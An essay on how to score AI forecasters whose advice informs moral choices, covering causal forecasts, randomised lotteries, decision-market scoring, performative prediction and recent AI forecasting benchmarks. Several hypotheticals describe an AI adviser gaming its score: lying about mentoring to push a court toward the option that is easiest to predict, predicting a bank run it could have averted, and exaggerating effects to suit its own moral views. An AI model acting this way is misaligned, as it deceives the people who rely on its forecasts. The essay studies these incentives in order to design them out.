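Statisticians say that each boy has two potential outcomes, Y₁ if he goes on the visit and Y₀ if he doesn't. Each outcome is 1 if he commits a new offence and 0 if he doesn't. The effect of the visit on him is Y₁ − Y₀, which is 1 if the visit leads him to offend, −1 if it prevents him from offending and 0 if it makes no difference. One of the two outcomes is always unknown, so nobody can observe the effect on any single boy. The average effect on a group is easier to learn, because we can average Y₁ over boys who went and Y₀ over boys who didn't, as long as the two sets of boys are alike.

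An adviser can therefore make two kinds of forecast about the visit. A conditional forecast is about what people will observe if some condition turns out to hold, such as "if he goes, there is a 42% chance that he will offend again". A causal forecast is about the difference between taking the action and not taking it, such as "going will raise his chance of offending by 12 percentage points". Statisticians write the probability of Y when X happens to be true as P(Y | X), and the probability of Y when somebody makes X true as P(Y | do(X)). The mother needs a causal forecast, but conditional forecasts are much easier to score.

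### A useless programme with a perfect record

Suppose a clinic runs a counselling programme for people who drink too much. Without help, 70% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases recover. The programme does nothing for anyone, and the clinic admits only mild cases. An adviser forecasts that 70% of people on the programme and 40% of everyone else will recover. Both forecasts come true, so the programme seems to raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points.

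| | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 70% (observed) | 70% (never observed) |
| Severe cases | 40% (never observed) | 40% (observed) |

The programme's effect is the difference between the two numbers in each row, which is zero in both. The adviser instead compared the two observed numbers, which are in different rows. If the clinic had admitted only severe cases, the same useless programme would have appeared to cut recovery by 30 points.

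An adviser who knows that the programme is useless would also forecast 70% and 40%. Both advisers can expect a Brier score of 0.21 on the people in the programme and 0.24 on the rest, which is the best anyone could do without knowing more about the individuals. Scoring them on ten thousand more patients wouldn't show which adviser is right. Their forecasts would differ only if the clinic changed its rules and admitted severe cases, because one adviser would expect many more of those patients to recover than the other would.

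Looking at mild and severe cases separately doesn't fix the problem here, because every mild case gets the programme. It works better when there are mild and severe cases both in the programme and outside it, and severity is the only relevant difference between the two groups. But doctors also consider things that aren't in the records, such as whether the patient seemed determined to stop.

The same problem appears in real data. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight points out that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death a little, if at all.

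Decisions cause a further difficulty because they reveal what the decision-maker knows or wants. Dynomight imagines betting on Tesla's share price if its chair, Robyn Denholm, fires Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they might also have heard a rumour that Denholm wants to ruin Musk. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may then damage the company. The traders would therefore expect a lower price if she fires him, even though they think the firing itself would raise it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, describes a similar case in which one fact, whether Kim Jong-un still ruled North Korea, affected both Hillary Clinton's chance of becoming president and the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. A market could link her election to an attack even if electing her would not cause one.

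When an AI adviser uses court files to assess whether prison visits keep boys from reoffending, the comparison is affected by how judges chose which boys to send. If judges send the boys who worry them most, those boys will reoffend more often than the others even if the visits are harmless. If judges send the boys they think they can still save, the visits will look effective even if they do nothing.

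### Trials, accidents and lotteries

Random assignment solves the clinic's problem because a coin toss doesn't depend on how ill anyone is. With equal numbers of mild and severe cases, about 55% of patients in each arm of a trial would recover. This would confirm the forecast of the adviser who expected no effect and show that the adviser who expected a 30-point effect was badly wrong. Researchers can therefore score causal forecasts by collecting them after a trial's design is fixed but before anyone knows its results. The economist Eva Vivalt has tested AI forecasts on economic trials.

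If a trial has 41 teenagers in each arm and about 30% of them reoffend, though, chance alone can move the difference between the arms by 20 percentage points in either direction. An AI adviser that correctly expects a five-point effect may still see a trial result of 15 points in the opposite direction. It should therefore forecast the trial's result, including the effect of chance, for example by giving the probability that the prison visitors' reoffending rate will be at least five points higher. Scoring such forecasts takes many trials, and trials cover only what researchers can and will randomise, which includes prison visits but hardly ever reporting a colleague or moving a parent into a care home.

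Natural experiments slightly widen the range of actions whose effects can be checked. In a natural experiment, an administrative accident or a rule change assigns people roughly at random, as a lottery would. The statistics are harder because researchers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

Fan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, built a similar test from five rule changes on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform where users can attach corrections to misleading posts. One change, in May 2025, introduced payments of 5 to 50 yuan for approved corrections. For each change, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the activity before it, including the trend and weekly rhythm, and projected that activity forward. AI systems then predicted whether each of four measures, such as the number of active contributors, would be above the projection, below it or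 within 20% of it in each of two periods, making 40 questions in total. The systems had some success predicting the direction of change, but simulations they guided reproduced the daily activity poorly.

Fan and colleagues don't claim that the rules caused the changes. If a scandal had filled Weibo with corrections in the same two weeks as a new rule, the test would have included those corrections in the change it measured after the rule. A forecaster who understood the rule perfectly would have lost points. Anyone who uses natural experiments to score advisers has to trust the projection of what would have happened without the intervention, and two statisticians may project differently.

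An organisation that makes the same decision repeatedly can produce its own evidence by randomising a small share of its cases. Suppose a county deals with 1,000 teenagers a year and normally keeps them out of prisons. It could send 5% of them, chosen by lot, on a prison visit. With 50 visitors, 950 others and a reoffending rate around 30%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, which is enough to detect a very large increase in reoffending within one year. After ten years, or in ten similar counties over one year, the margin would fall to about four points.

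### Rewarding honest forecasts about options nobody takes

Lotteries also affect whether an adviser has a reason to be honest. Suppose a court can give a group of boys a mentor, which would keep 60% of them out of trouble, or do nothing, which would keep only 10% out. The court always takes the option with the better forecast, then gives the adviser a Brier score for that option, where lower is better. If the adviser reports what it believes, the court chooses mentoring and the adviser expects a score of 0.24. If it says that mentoring would keep only 5% out of trouble, the court does nothing, and nobody catches the lie because no boy gets a mentor. The adviser is then scored on its honest 10% forecast for doing nothing, so it expects 0.09.

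This adviser doesn't care about the boys either way and steers the court towards the option whose results are easiest to predict. An AI system with no desire for money could learn to do the same if developers used this score as a training target, even if nobody intended it.

A market of forecasters has the same weakness. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's true chance is only one third. The market rewards experts for improving on the previous forecast for the option the company chooses. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no correction. If the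 expert reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert believes is the worse option, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking option cannot, in general, reward honest forecasts about all the options. They found that such a decision-maker can get a single expert to reveal which option is best, but in a market with many experts no scoring rule always rewards honesty.

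The repair comes from Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and then divides the score for the chosen option by that chance:

*weighted score = ordinary score ÷ probability of choosing that option*

When an option with a 5% chance is selected, the score for its forecast is multiplied by 20. For an option with a 95% chance, the score is multiplied by about 1.05. On average, dividing by an option's chance of selection cancels out the effect of that chance. The adviser's expected total score is therefore the same as if the court had tried every option and scored every forecast in the ordinary way, so the adviser can't gain by influencing the choice.

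In the mentoring example, suppose the court takes the better-looking option 95% of the time. An honest adviser's expected penalty is 0.24 for mentoring plus 0.09 for doing nothing, for a total of 0.33. If the adviser falsely claims that mentoring works 5% of the time, the court will rarely choose mentoring, but when it does, the error counts 20 times as much. The adviser's total expected penalty therefore rises to 0.63.

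Chen and colleagues also prove that the lottery is necessary. If an option has no chance of being chosen, two advisers who disagree only about that option will always get the same score, so the score gives neither a reason to report honestly. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters only have to trust that every option has some chance, without knowing the exact chances.

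Hanson's futarchy, in which a policy passes if betting markets forecast more welfare with it than without it, has a version of the same defect. Dynomight illustrates it with two coins. Traders bet on each coin coming up heads, the organiser flips the one with the higher price, and bets on the other are refunded. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should be willing to pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will pay out. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

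One commenter on the post replies that this works only while a trader's own bid doesn't cause the flip, so it distorts the prices of unlikely options more than the final choice. Hanson disputes the size of the problem in the title of his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. The dispute matters less if the organiser sometimes uses a lottery to choose which coin to flip, and settles only the bets on those flips. Traders then have no reason to pay more for coin B than its 59% chance of heads justifies.

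### When the options differ morally

The lottery obliges people to do what they think is worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) treats this as an inefficiency and proposes forecasting a proxy to avoid it. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager who could hire the faster of two developers would ever promise to risk hiring the slower one, and call such a promise "simply not credible behavior".

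In moral cases, the harm falls on somebody else. If prison visits raise the chance of reoffending from 30% to 42%, as the pooled trials would imply, a county that sends 50 boys a year to keep its adviser honest can expect about six more of them to reoffend. A smaller lottery hurts fewer people but makes the scores vary more. When an action has a 1% chance of being chosen, its outcome counts 100-fold, and Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

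Medical ethics usually permits random assignment when experts are unsure which treatment is better. By that standard, a county in 1979 could ethically have assigned prison visits by lottery, and probably should have. A county that has read the nine trials no longer has that justification. As its adviser improves, the county can justify a lottery in fewer cases.

Some options should not be chosen at random, even with a tiny probability. For example, it would be wrong to strip-search one child in every thousand to test a forecast about strip searches. Because that option is never tried, an adviser can make any claim about its effects without losing points. An adviser who thinks the searches are wrong might claim that they would double reoffending, and one who favours them might claim that they would halve it. An excellent record of forecasts about mentoring, curfews and football clubs would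 be some evidence about which adviser to believe, but neither would have had the usual reason to be careful about strip searches.

The obvious compromise is to limit the lottery to acceptable options. This gives an adviser good reasons to be honest about the choices a decent court would consider, but leaves the other options unscored. People who disagree about what is acceptable will disagree about which options to include, so their values will also affect which facts they can learn this way.

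The court could avoid the lottery by asking only which action to take. Chen and colleagues (in the paper with the solar example) show that, for a broad class of preferences, a decision-maker can get a single expert to recommend the option the decision-maker would prefer. Roughly, the expert's reward depends on how well things turn out for the decision-maker. For a moral recommendation, someone then has to put a number on how well things turned out, including how bad a frightened child is compared with a burglary. The court would also have little to check, because it would get the recommendation without the probabilities behind it.

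All of this assumes that the adviser cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who also have a stake in the decision. An AI system with moral views of its own may be such an expert. If it thinks that prison visits are wrong, it has a reason, apart from its score, to exaggerate their effect on crime, and a weighting designed for advisers with no stake in the decision may be too weak to prevent this.

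### Replaying a simulated world

In a computer game, anyone can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses this to score causal forecasts directly. The benchmark, released in June, runs on Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players run several civilisations that build cities, trade, develop technology and fight. The forecaster gets a report on the first 60 turns, about 300 lines in one example, and answers questions such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The game then continues, which shows whether the forecasts were right.

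To test a causal forecast, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game at turn 60 and alter the copy. In one pilot they switch a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they add 500 gold to its treasury. They tell the forecaster about the change, play the altered game and score the forecasts against what happens in it. Because the researchers made the change themselves, the forecaster can't infer anything else about the civilisation from it. If the civilisation had become a republic on its own, that might have been a sign that it was already richer.

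The pilots produced mixed results. Nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each made forecasts closer to the outcome in the altered game when they knew about the intervention. The average gain was 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to do much worse in a separate pilot. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 with a placebo condition that changed nothing, but it rose to 0.360 when the condition was a real switch to a republic. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

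Lee and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.5 responded to the content of the intervention rather than to the word "if". That seems right, but the three scores aren't enough to explain what went wrong. The model may have had a false idea of what a republic does, or the altered games may have been harder to predict. Comparing its forecasts for the same altered game with and without the news, as the researchers did for the other nine models, would help distinguish these explanations.

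Lee and colleagues describe the intervention runs as demonstrations, not a fully powered test. The models are from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best systems now. The released benchmark also doesn't yet include conditional questions based on natural differences between games, so testers can't use it to measure whether a model confuses the two kinds of forecast. The researchers say a large collection of simulated games could supply these questions. They also suggest playing the same position many times with different random numbers, so that testers could compare a forecast of 70% with the share of replays in which the event happened.

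The mother may not learn much from an adviser's success at Freeciv. Across 30 models, rankings on the game's yes-or-no questions agreed only moderately with rankings on *ForecastBench*, which uses real events (a correlation of 0.43). The game has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow them, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting it may not carry over to worlds with more human adversaries. They suggest adding simulations in which AI characters respond to social pressure. A simulated prison visit would be easy to replay. But the mother wants to know how a frightened 15-year-old would react, and the programmers would have to decide that themselves, so a good score would show only that the adviser agreed with them.

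### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can affect the outcome directly, as well as through the action it informs. Suppose a city plans to close a shelter and an AI system forecasts how likely the closure is to set off a large protest. A high forecast might frighten the council into softening the plan, which would make a protest less likely. It might also convince angry residents that many others share their anger, which would make a protest more likely. Perdomo and colleagues named this effect performative prediction in 2020.

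In the case where the council softens the plan, a forecast of 0% leads it to do nothing, and the chance of a protest is 90%. Each ten-point increase in the forecast lowers that chance by six points. A forecast of 90% would therefore leave a true chance of only 36%, and the system would appear to have exaggerated the risk even though its warning helped the city. Only a forecast of about 56% would remain correct after publication. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty.

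When a forecast feeds on itself, there can be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. If p is the published probability, the true probability becomes

*p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)*

This equals p at 10%, 60% and 90%, so a forecaster could honestly give any of the three. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% have the same expected penalty (0.09), although a 10% forecast leaves the bank fairly safe and a 90% forecast makes it very likely to fail.

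The forecast with the best expected score is dishonest. If the system says that a run is certain, the true chance under the formula is 94.6%, and the expected penalty is only 0.054. A system that chose its forecasts purely to minimise its Brier score would therefore predict the collapse of a bank that a lower forecast could have saved, and it would have an excellent record.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, has cases in which the only honest forecast doesn't have the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. The problem can be partly fixed for yes-or-no questions. If the forecast has limited influence, one can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible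 for questions with three or more possible outcomes, such as whether residents will accept the closure, protest or riot.

Another approach is to train the system without rewarding it for its influence. One method is to fit a new forecast to the outcomes that followed the last one, publish it and repeat. If the forecasts converge, they converge on a fixed point. In the bank example, a first forecast of 30% would produce a true chance of about 25%, and repetition would bring the forecast down to 10%. A first forecast of 75% would rise to 90%. A forecaster who reached either number would be honest, but whether the bank survived would depend largely on the starting guess.

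Testers can avoid the problem by keeping forecasts sealed until the outcome is known. Sealed forecasts show how well the adviser predicts events that its forecasts haven't influenced, which is fine for a test but less useful for judging advice that people will follow. To measure the effect of publishing, a city could choose at random which protest forecasts to publish, then compare what happens after published and sealed ones. This would again leave a choice with moral consequences to chance, because some of the sealed forecasts would be warnings that residents might have wanted to hear.

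## How well AI systems predict events and the effects of policies

By late 2026, the best AI systems predicted public events about as well as the best human forecasters, and predicted the results of economic trials better than simple rules of thumb. Predicting trial results matters more for moral advice, because a recommendation usually depends on what an action will change. But nearly all this evidence comes from questions that could be settled within months, and a lot of moral advice depends on premises that take much longer to check.

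### Wars, prices and elections

In October 2025, AI systems were still clearly worse than superforecasters at predicting events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model then on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, while superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The institute, which runs ForecastBench, projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

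AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute tested each system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 14% of the time. None of the gaps is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

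Half the questions on ForecastBench come from data series such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on these in May, which isn't very surprising, since a computer can work out a base rate from a long series faster than a person can. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute considers these market questions the better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on them.

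Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results complained that comparing one AI model with the median of a crowd is unfair, because the median usually beats most of the crowd's members. Cassi's system partly answers this complaint because it also draws on several forecasts.

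The human scores are the weak point in the comparison because the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in July 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their scores with those of systems that answered later questions, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives this problem more weight. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its points are good. The superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss questions and revise their answers, and teams have forecast better than individuals in trials. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions need little judgement, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

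Its other evidence is a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters were certain there would be a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI system's was at times below 90%. But being certain instead of 90% sure improves the Brier score on one question by only 0.01, so this example is weak evidence.

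### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price for each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it may have done little more than copy them.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. Of 527 entrants with enough settled market questions, 442 did significantly worse than that. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few of 527 entrants would look good by luck.

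The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, beat them by 0.017 on the Brier scale (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's system beat the prices by 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040). Dominus argues that these two results should be read without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard of comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. Cassi drew attention by topping the same leaderboard, so its selection may partly reflect luck.

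Dominus also reports scores for ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the search tools and other aids that the top entrants use. On an index where higher is better and answering 50% to everything scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without seeing a price, so they had almost no ability to predict these questions on their own. Seeing the price raised their score to 68.1, slightly below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it.

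The mother needs an adviser that can make predictions without a market price. Cassi's system may well be able to do this, but its score on market questions doesn't show that it can. About half of those questions also had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which means the crowd already considered them nearly settled.

### People and machines on the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The best recent comparison comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce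 a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

| Season | Professionals' lead over the bot team (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus for the claim that professionals were beating bots by a large margin, but that claim is now out of date. Individual experts still have some advantage, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of AI system also matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

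AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the cup for the first time, and other AI systems finished second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours of work and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

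The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and one contest involves a lot of luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, calls such wins "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Some of the start-ups also bet on their forecasts. One, FutureSearch, had made 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000 by betting where its AI system disagreed with the market, which is mild evidence that an AI system can find mistakes in market prices. A developer at another start-up turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but people hear about such results because they are extreme.

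A model with a good average score can also predict poorly in some subjects. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four 2025 models without search tools. The models picked the right outcome on 84–88% of questions about geopolitics but only 40–56% of questions about finance. The test had only 25 questions per subject and the models are old, so the exact figures don't matter much.

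Karkar and Chopra's test of news is more relevant to advice. They gave the models up to ten news snippets per question, which improved predictions on some subjects and worsened them on others. One model had correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, but it switched to the wrong answer when it was given headlines saying that such a rise was likely. A nurse who pastes hospital gossip about a surgeon into her question could get a similarly mistaken answer, since the model may treat repetition of a rumour as evidence for it.

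### From events to actions

Predicting what will happen if someone acts, known as conditional forecasting, is harder than predicting whether something will happen. In November 2026, after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions in the institute's tests about a year earlier. The experts thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. The company Cassi disagrees about its own system. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, but it has a commercial interest in saying they are good, and the institute's new benchmark for such questions isn't ready.

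ForecastBench also contains only yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out. But the mother needs to know how much a prison visit would change her son's chance of offending. Researchers can test such forecasts in replayable simulations, but also against real-world results from randomised trials.

### Predicting trials before the results are out

Economists often register a detailed plan before they run a trial. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave such plans to six AI models and asked them to predict the results. She used only papers whose findings became public after the models' stated knowledge cut-off. The models had no web access or other tools.

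Vivalt began with 100 candidate records and kept 39 papers. The trials covered subjects such as AI tutoring, help for job seekers and HIV medication, and two studies without random assignment covered school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks. Two AI models wrote and reviewed 14,103 questions using only the studies' plans. One question was by how many percentage points a pricing scheme would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. Most of the questions had no clear counterpart in the published results, and after further checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

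Vivalt converted all effects into standard deviations to compare effects on test scores with effects on wages. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs 30% of the time, like reoffending in the earlier examples, one standard deviation is about 46 percentage points.

For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, only papers from May 2026 onwards counted, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. That sounds tiny, but most of the effects were small, so even a crude guess would often be close. Predicting the average effect from the other papers every time had a median error of 0.082. The mean squared error, which penalises big misses more heavily, shows a similar advantage:

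| Forecaster, papers from May 2026 onwards | Mean squared error | After removing the trials' own sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Zero every time | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last column uses only the 538 questions for which Vivalt could find or recover a standard error. Astra's squared error was about 39% lower than that of the average effect before adjustment for sampling error, and about 55% lower after. The newer models barely differ from each other, and 21 papers are too few to rank them.

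The models also gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained 74.7–82.9% of results, which is consistent with 80%. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65.3%. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the width of a range gives some indication of how reliable the forecast is. This may be as useful as the forecast itself to someone deciding which premises to check.

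### Is an error of 0.053 small enough?

The mother in the earlier example counted a new offence as 50 times as bad as a frightening afternoon, so a visit was worthwhile only if it cut the chance of offending by more than two percentage points. Suppose an adviser as accurate as Astra forecasts a cut of five points. For reoffending, Astra's median error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.4 points, and its average error of 0.098 is about 4.5. A true cut more than three points smaller than forecast would reverse the advice, and errors of that size are common. The mother should therefore ask for the full range of likely effects as well as the five-point estimate.

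A county deciding between ten programmes could tolerate these errors more easily, because it can be wrong about several programmes and still do better, on average, than by picking at random.

### Which trials the sample leaves out

The models may have seen some results before forecasting them, so Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and excluded any paper with one. The models recognised some results from the excluded papers but none from the 39 she kept. She also removed the best-forecast papers one by one, up to about half of the sample. Every model still forecast the remaining results more accurately than the average effect did, so a few leaks can't explain the result.

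A bigger limitation for moral advice is that these studies were well documented. A trial plan describes who will take part, what will happen to them and how researchers will measure the outcome. Trials with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast, although the pattern varied between models. The mother's question might be only three sentences long. She could improve her chances of an accurate forecast by describing the visit in detail, but she may not know some of the details, such as whether the inmates will shout.

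Vivalt compared the models with predictions based on an older collection of development studies, but not with people forecasting the same trials. She predicted the effect in each older study by pooling the others on the same intervention and outcome. After she rescaled the older effects to match the newer sample, the pooled predictions had a mean squared error of 0.035, against Astra's 0.021, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.116). So nobody has yet shown that asking Astra is better than reading a good review of past trials, though many interventions have no such review.

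The sample also contains few harmful effects. Most results and forecasts were close to zero or beneficial, so a forecaster can do well on Vivalt's questions without being good at spotting programmes that backfire, as prison visits may.

### Policies that surprised people

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published policy findings, many of them surprising. In one, Israeli daycare centres started fining parents for picking up their children late, and lateness went up, apparently because parents began to see the fine as a price. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 answers.

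The models were right 79.6% of the time, but that figure overstates their skill. Fourteen of the 40 cases were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a minimum wage increase had reduced employment, and the models got 98.7% of these right. The correct answer to all 14 was no, so a program that always answered "no" would have got 100%. In the other 26 cases, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. They were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the daycare fines, they were right only 39% of the time.

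The paper's explanation is that intuition overrides the models' knowledge. The overall figures don't fit this explanation very well, because when the models had to predict a direction, they were right about as often on findings that match common expectations (68.2%) as on findings that contradict them (69%).

The wording of the questions may explain many of the errors. They asked what would have happened if the policy had *not* been implemented, so the correct answer for the daycare fines was that lateness would have decreased. A model that had learned that the fines increased lateness could miss the "not" and answer "increase". This mistake would affect answers about both obvious and surprising findings. It would also explain why, when the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease".

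Asking the models to think step by step raised their accuracy on the direction of effects from 72% to 93.1%, which is also consistent with the errors being misreadings. But the gain was only about half as large for surprising findings as for obvious ones (13.8 points against 26.7), so intuition may still cause some of the errors.

Telling a model that it was an experienced econometrician lowered its accuracy in predicting the direction of an effect to 53.3%. Telling it that some analysts saw no meaningful effect lowered its accuracy to 34.2%, about as good as guessing. A mother who mentions that her neighbour thinks prison visits make no difference could therefore get a worse forecast than one who doesn't. She would get a better forecast by leaving out the neighbour's view and asking the model to list the ways a visit might change her son's behaviour before it answers.

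The best model, GPT-5.2, was right 96.3% of the time overall and 94.3% on direction. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine got 63–65% of the cases right. GPT-5.2 had probably read about the findings, which were famous and came out between 1990 and 2020, long before the model existed, so its score doesn't show that it could have predicted them. The paper points out that the models did no better on studies with more citations, but in a set chosen for prominence, even the less-cited studies may be familiar.

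One person also chose the cases, classified them and decided on the right answers. For Scared Straight, that person's answer was that crime would have decreased without the program. This agrees with the review by Petrosino and colleagues but not with the later one by van der Put and colleagues, so a model that had read both and answered "no significant change" would have been marked wrong for a defensible answer.

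### Premises about the distant future

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Accuracy falls over longer periods, even for excellent human forecasters. The Hindustan Times cites research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Nobody knows how quickly AI systems' accuracy falls as they forecast further ahead, because good systems haven't existed long enough to test this. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, but he has no rigorous test of this.

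Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of forecasts over 25 years, but it covers only human forecasters. An ideal experiment would have an AI system with no knowledge of modern events forecast them. The problems with leaks suggest that removing that knowledge from an existing model would be very difficult.

Suppose a council asks an AI system whether to flood a village to build a reservoir that will protect a city from drought in 2070. The harm to the villagers is near and easy to predict, while the benefit depends on rainfall and population decades from now. Advice to make a sacrifice for the future often involves near-term harms and distant benefits, so the system's record of past predictions mostly shows how well it predicts the harms. The council can use that record to judge the system's estimates of the construction budget and the number of families who will have to move. For the drought,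 it should find out how low the probability would have to be for the advice to change, and then ask whether informed people consider that figure plausible.

### Premises about rare disasters

A forecaster can underestimate a rare risk tenfold for years without anyone noticing. Suppose an adviser gives 100 separate events a 0.1% chance each, and the true chance is 1%. If the events are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and the adviser's forecasts will look accurate. Ten thousand such forecasts would be enough to reveal the error, but few people keep records that long, and for some disasters there will never be enough cases.

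AI systems that rely on crowd forecasts instead of making their own could inherit the crowd's biases. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

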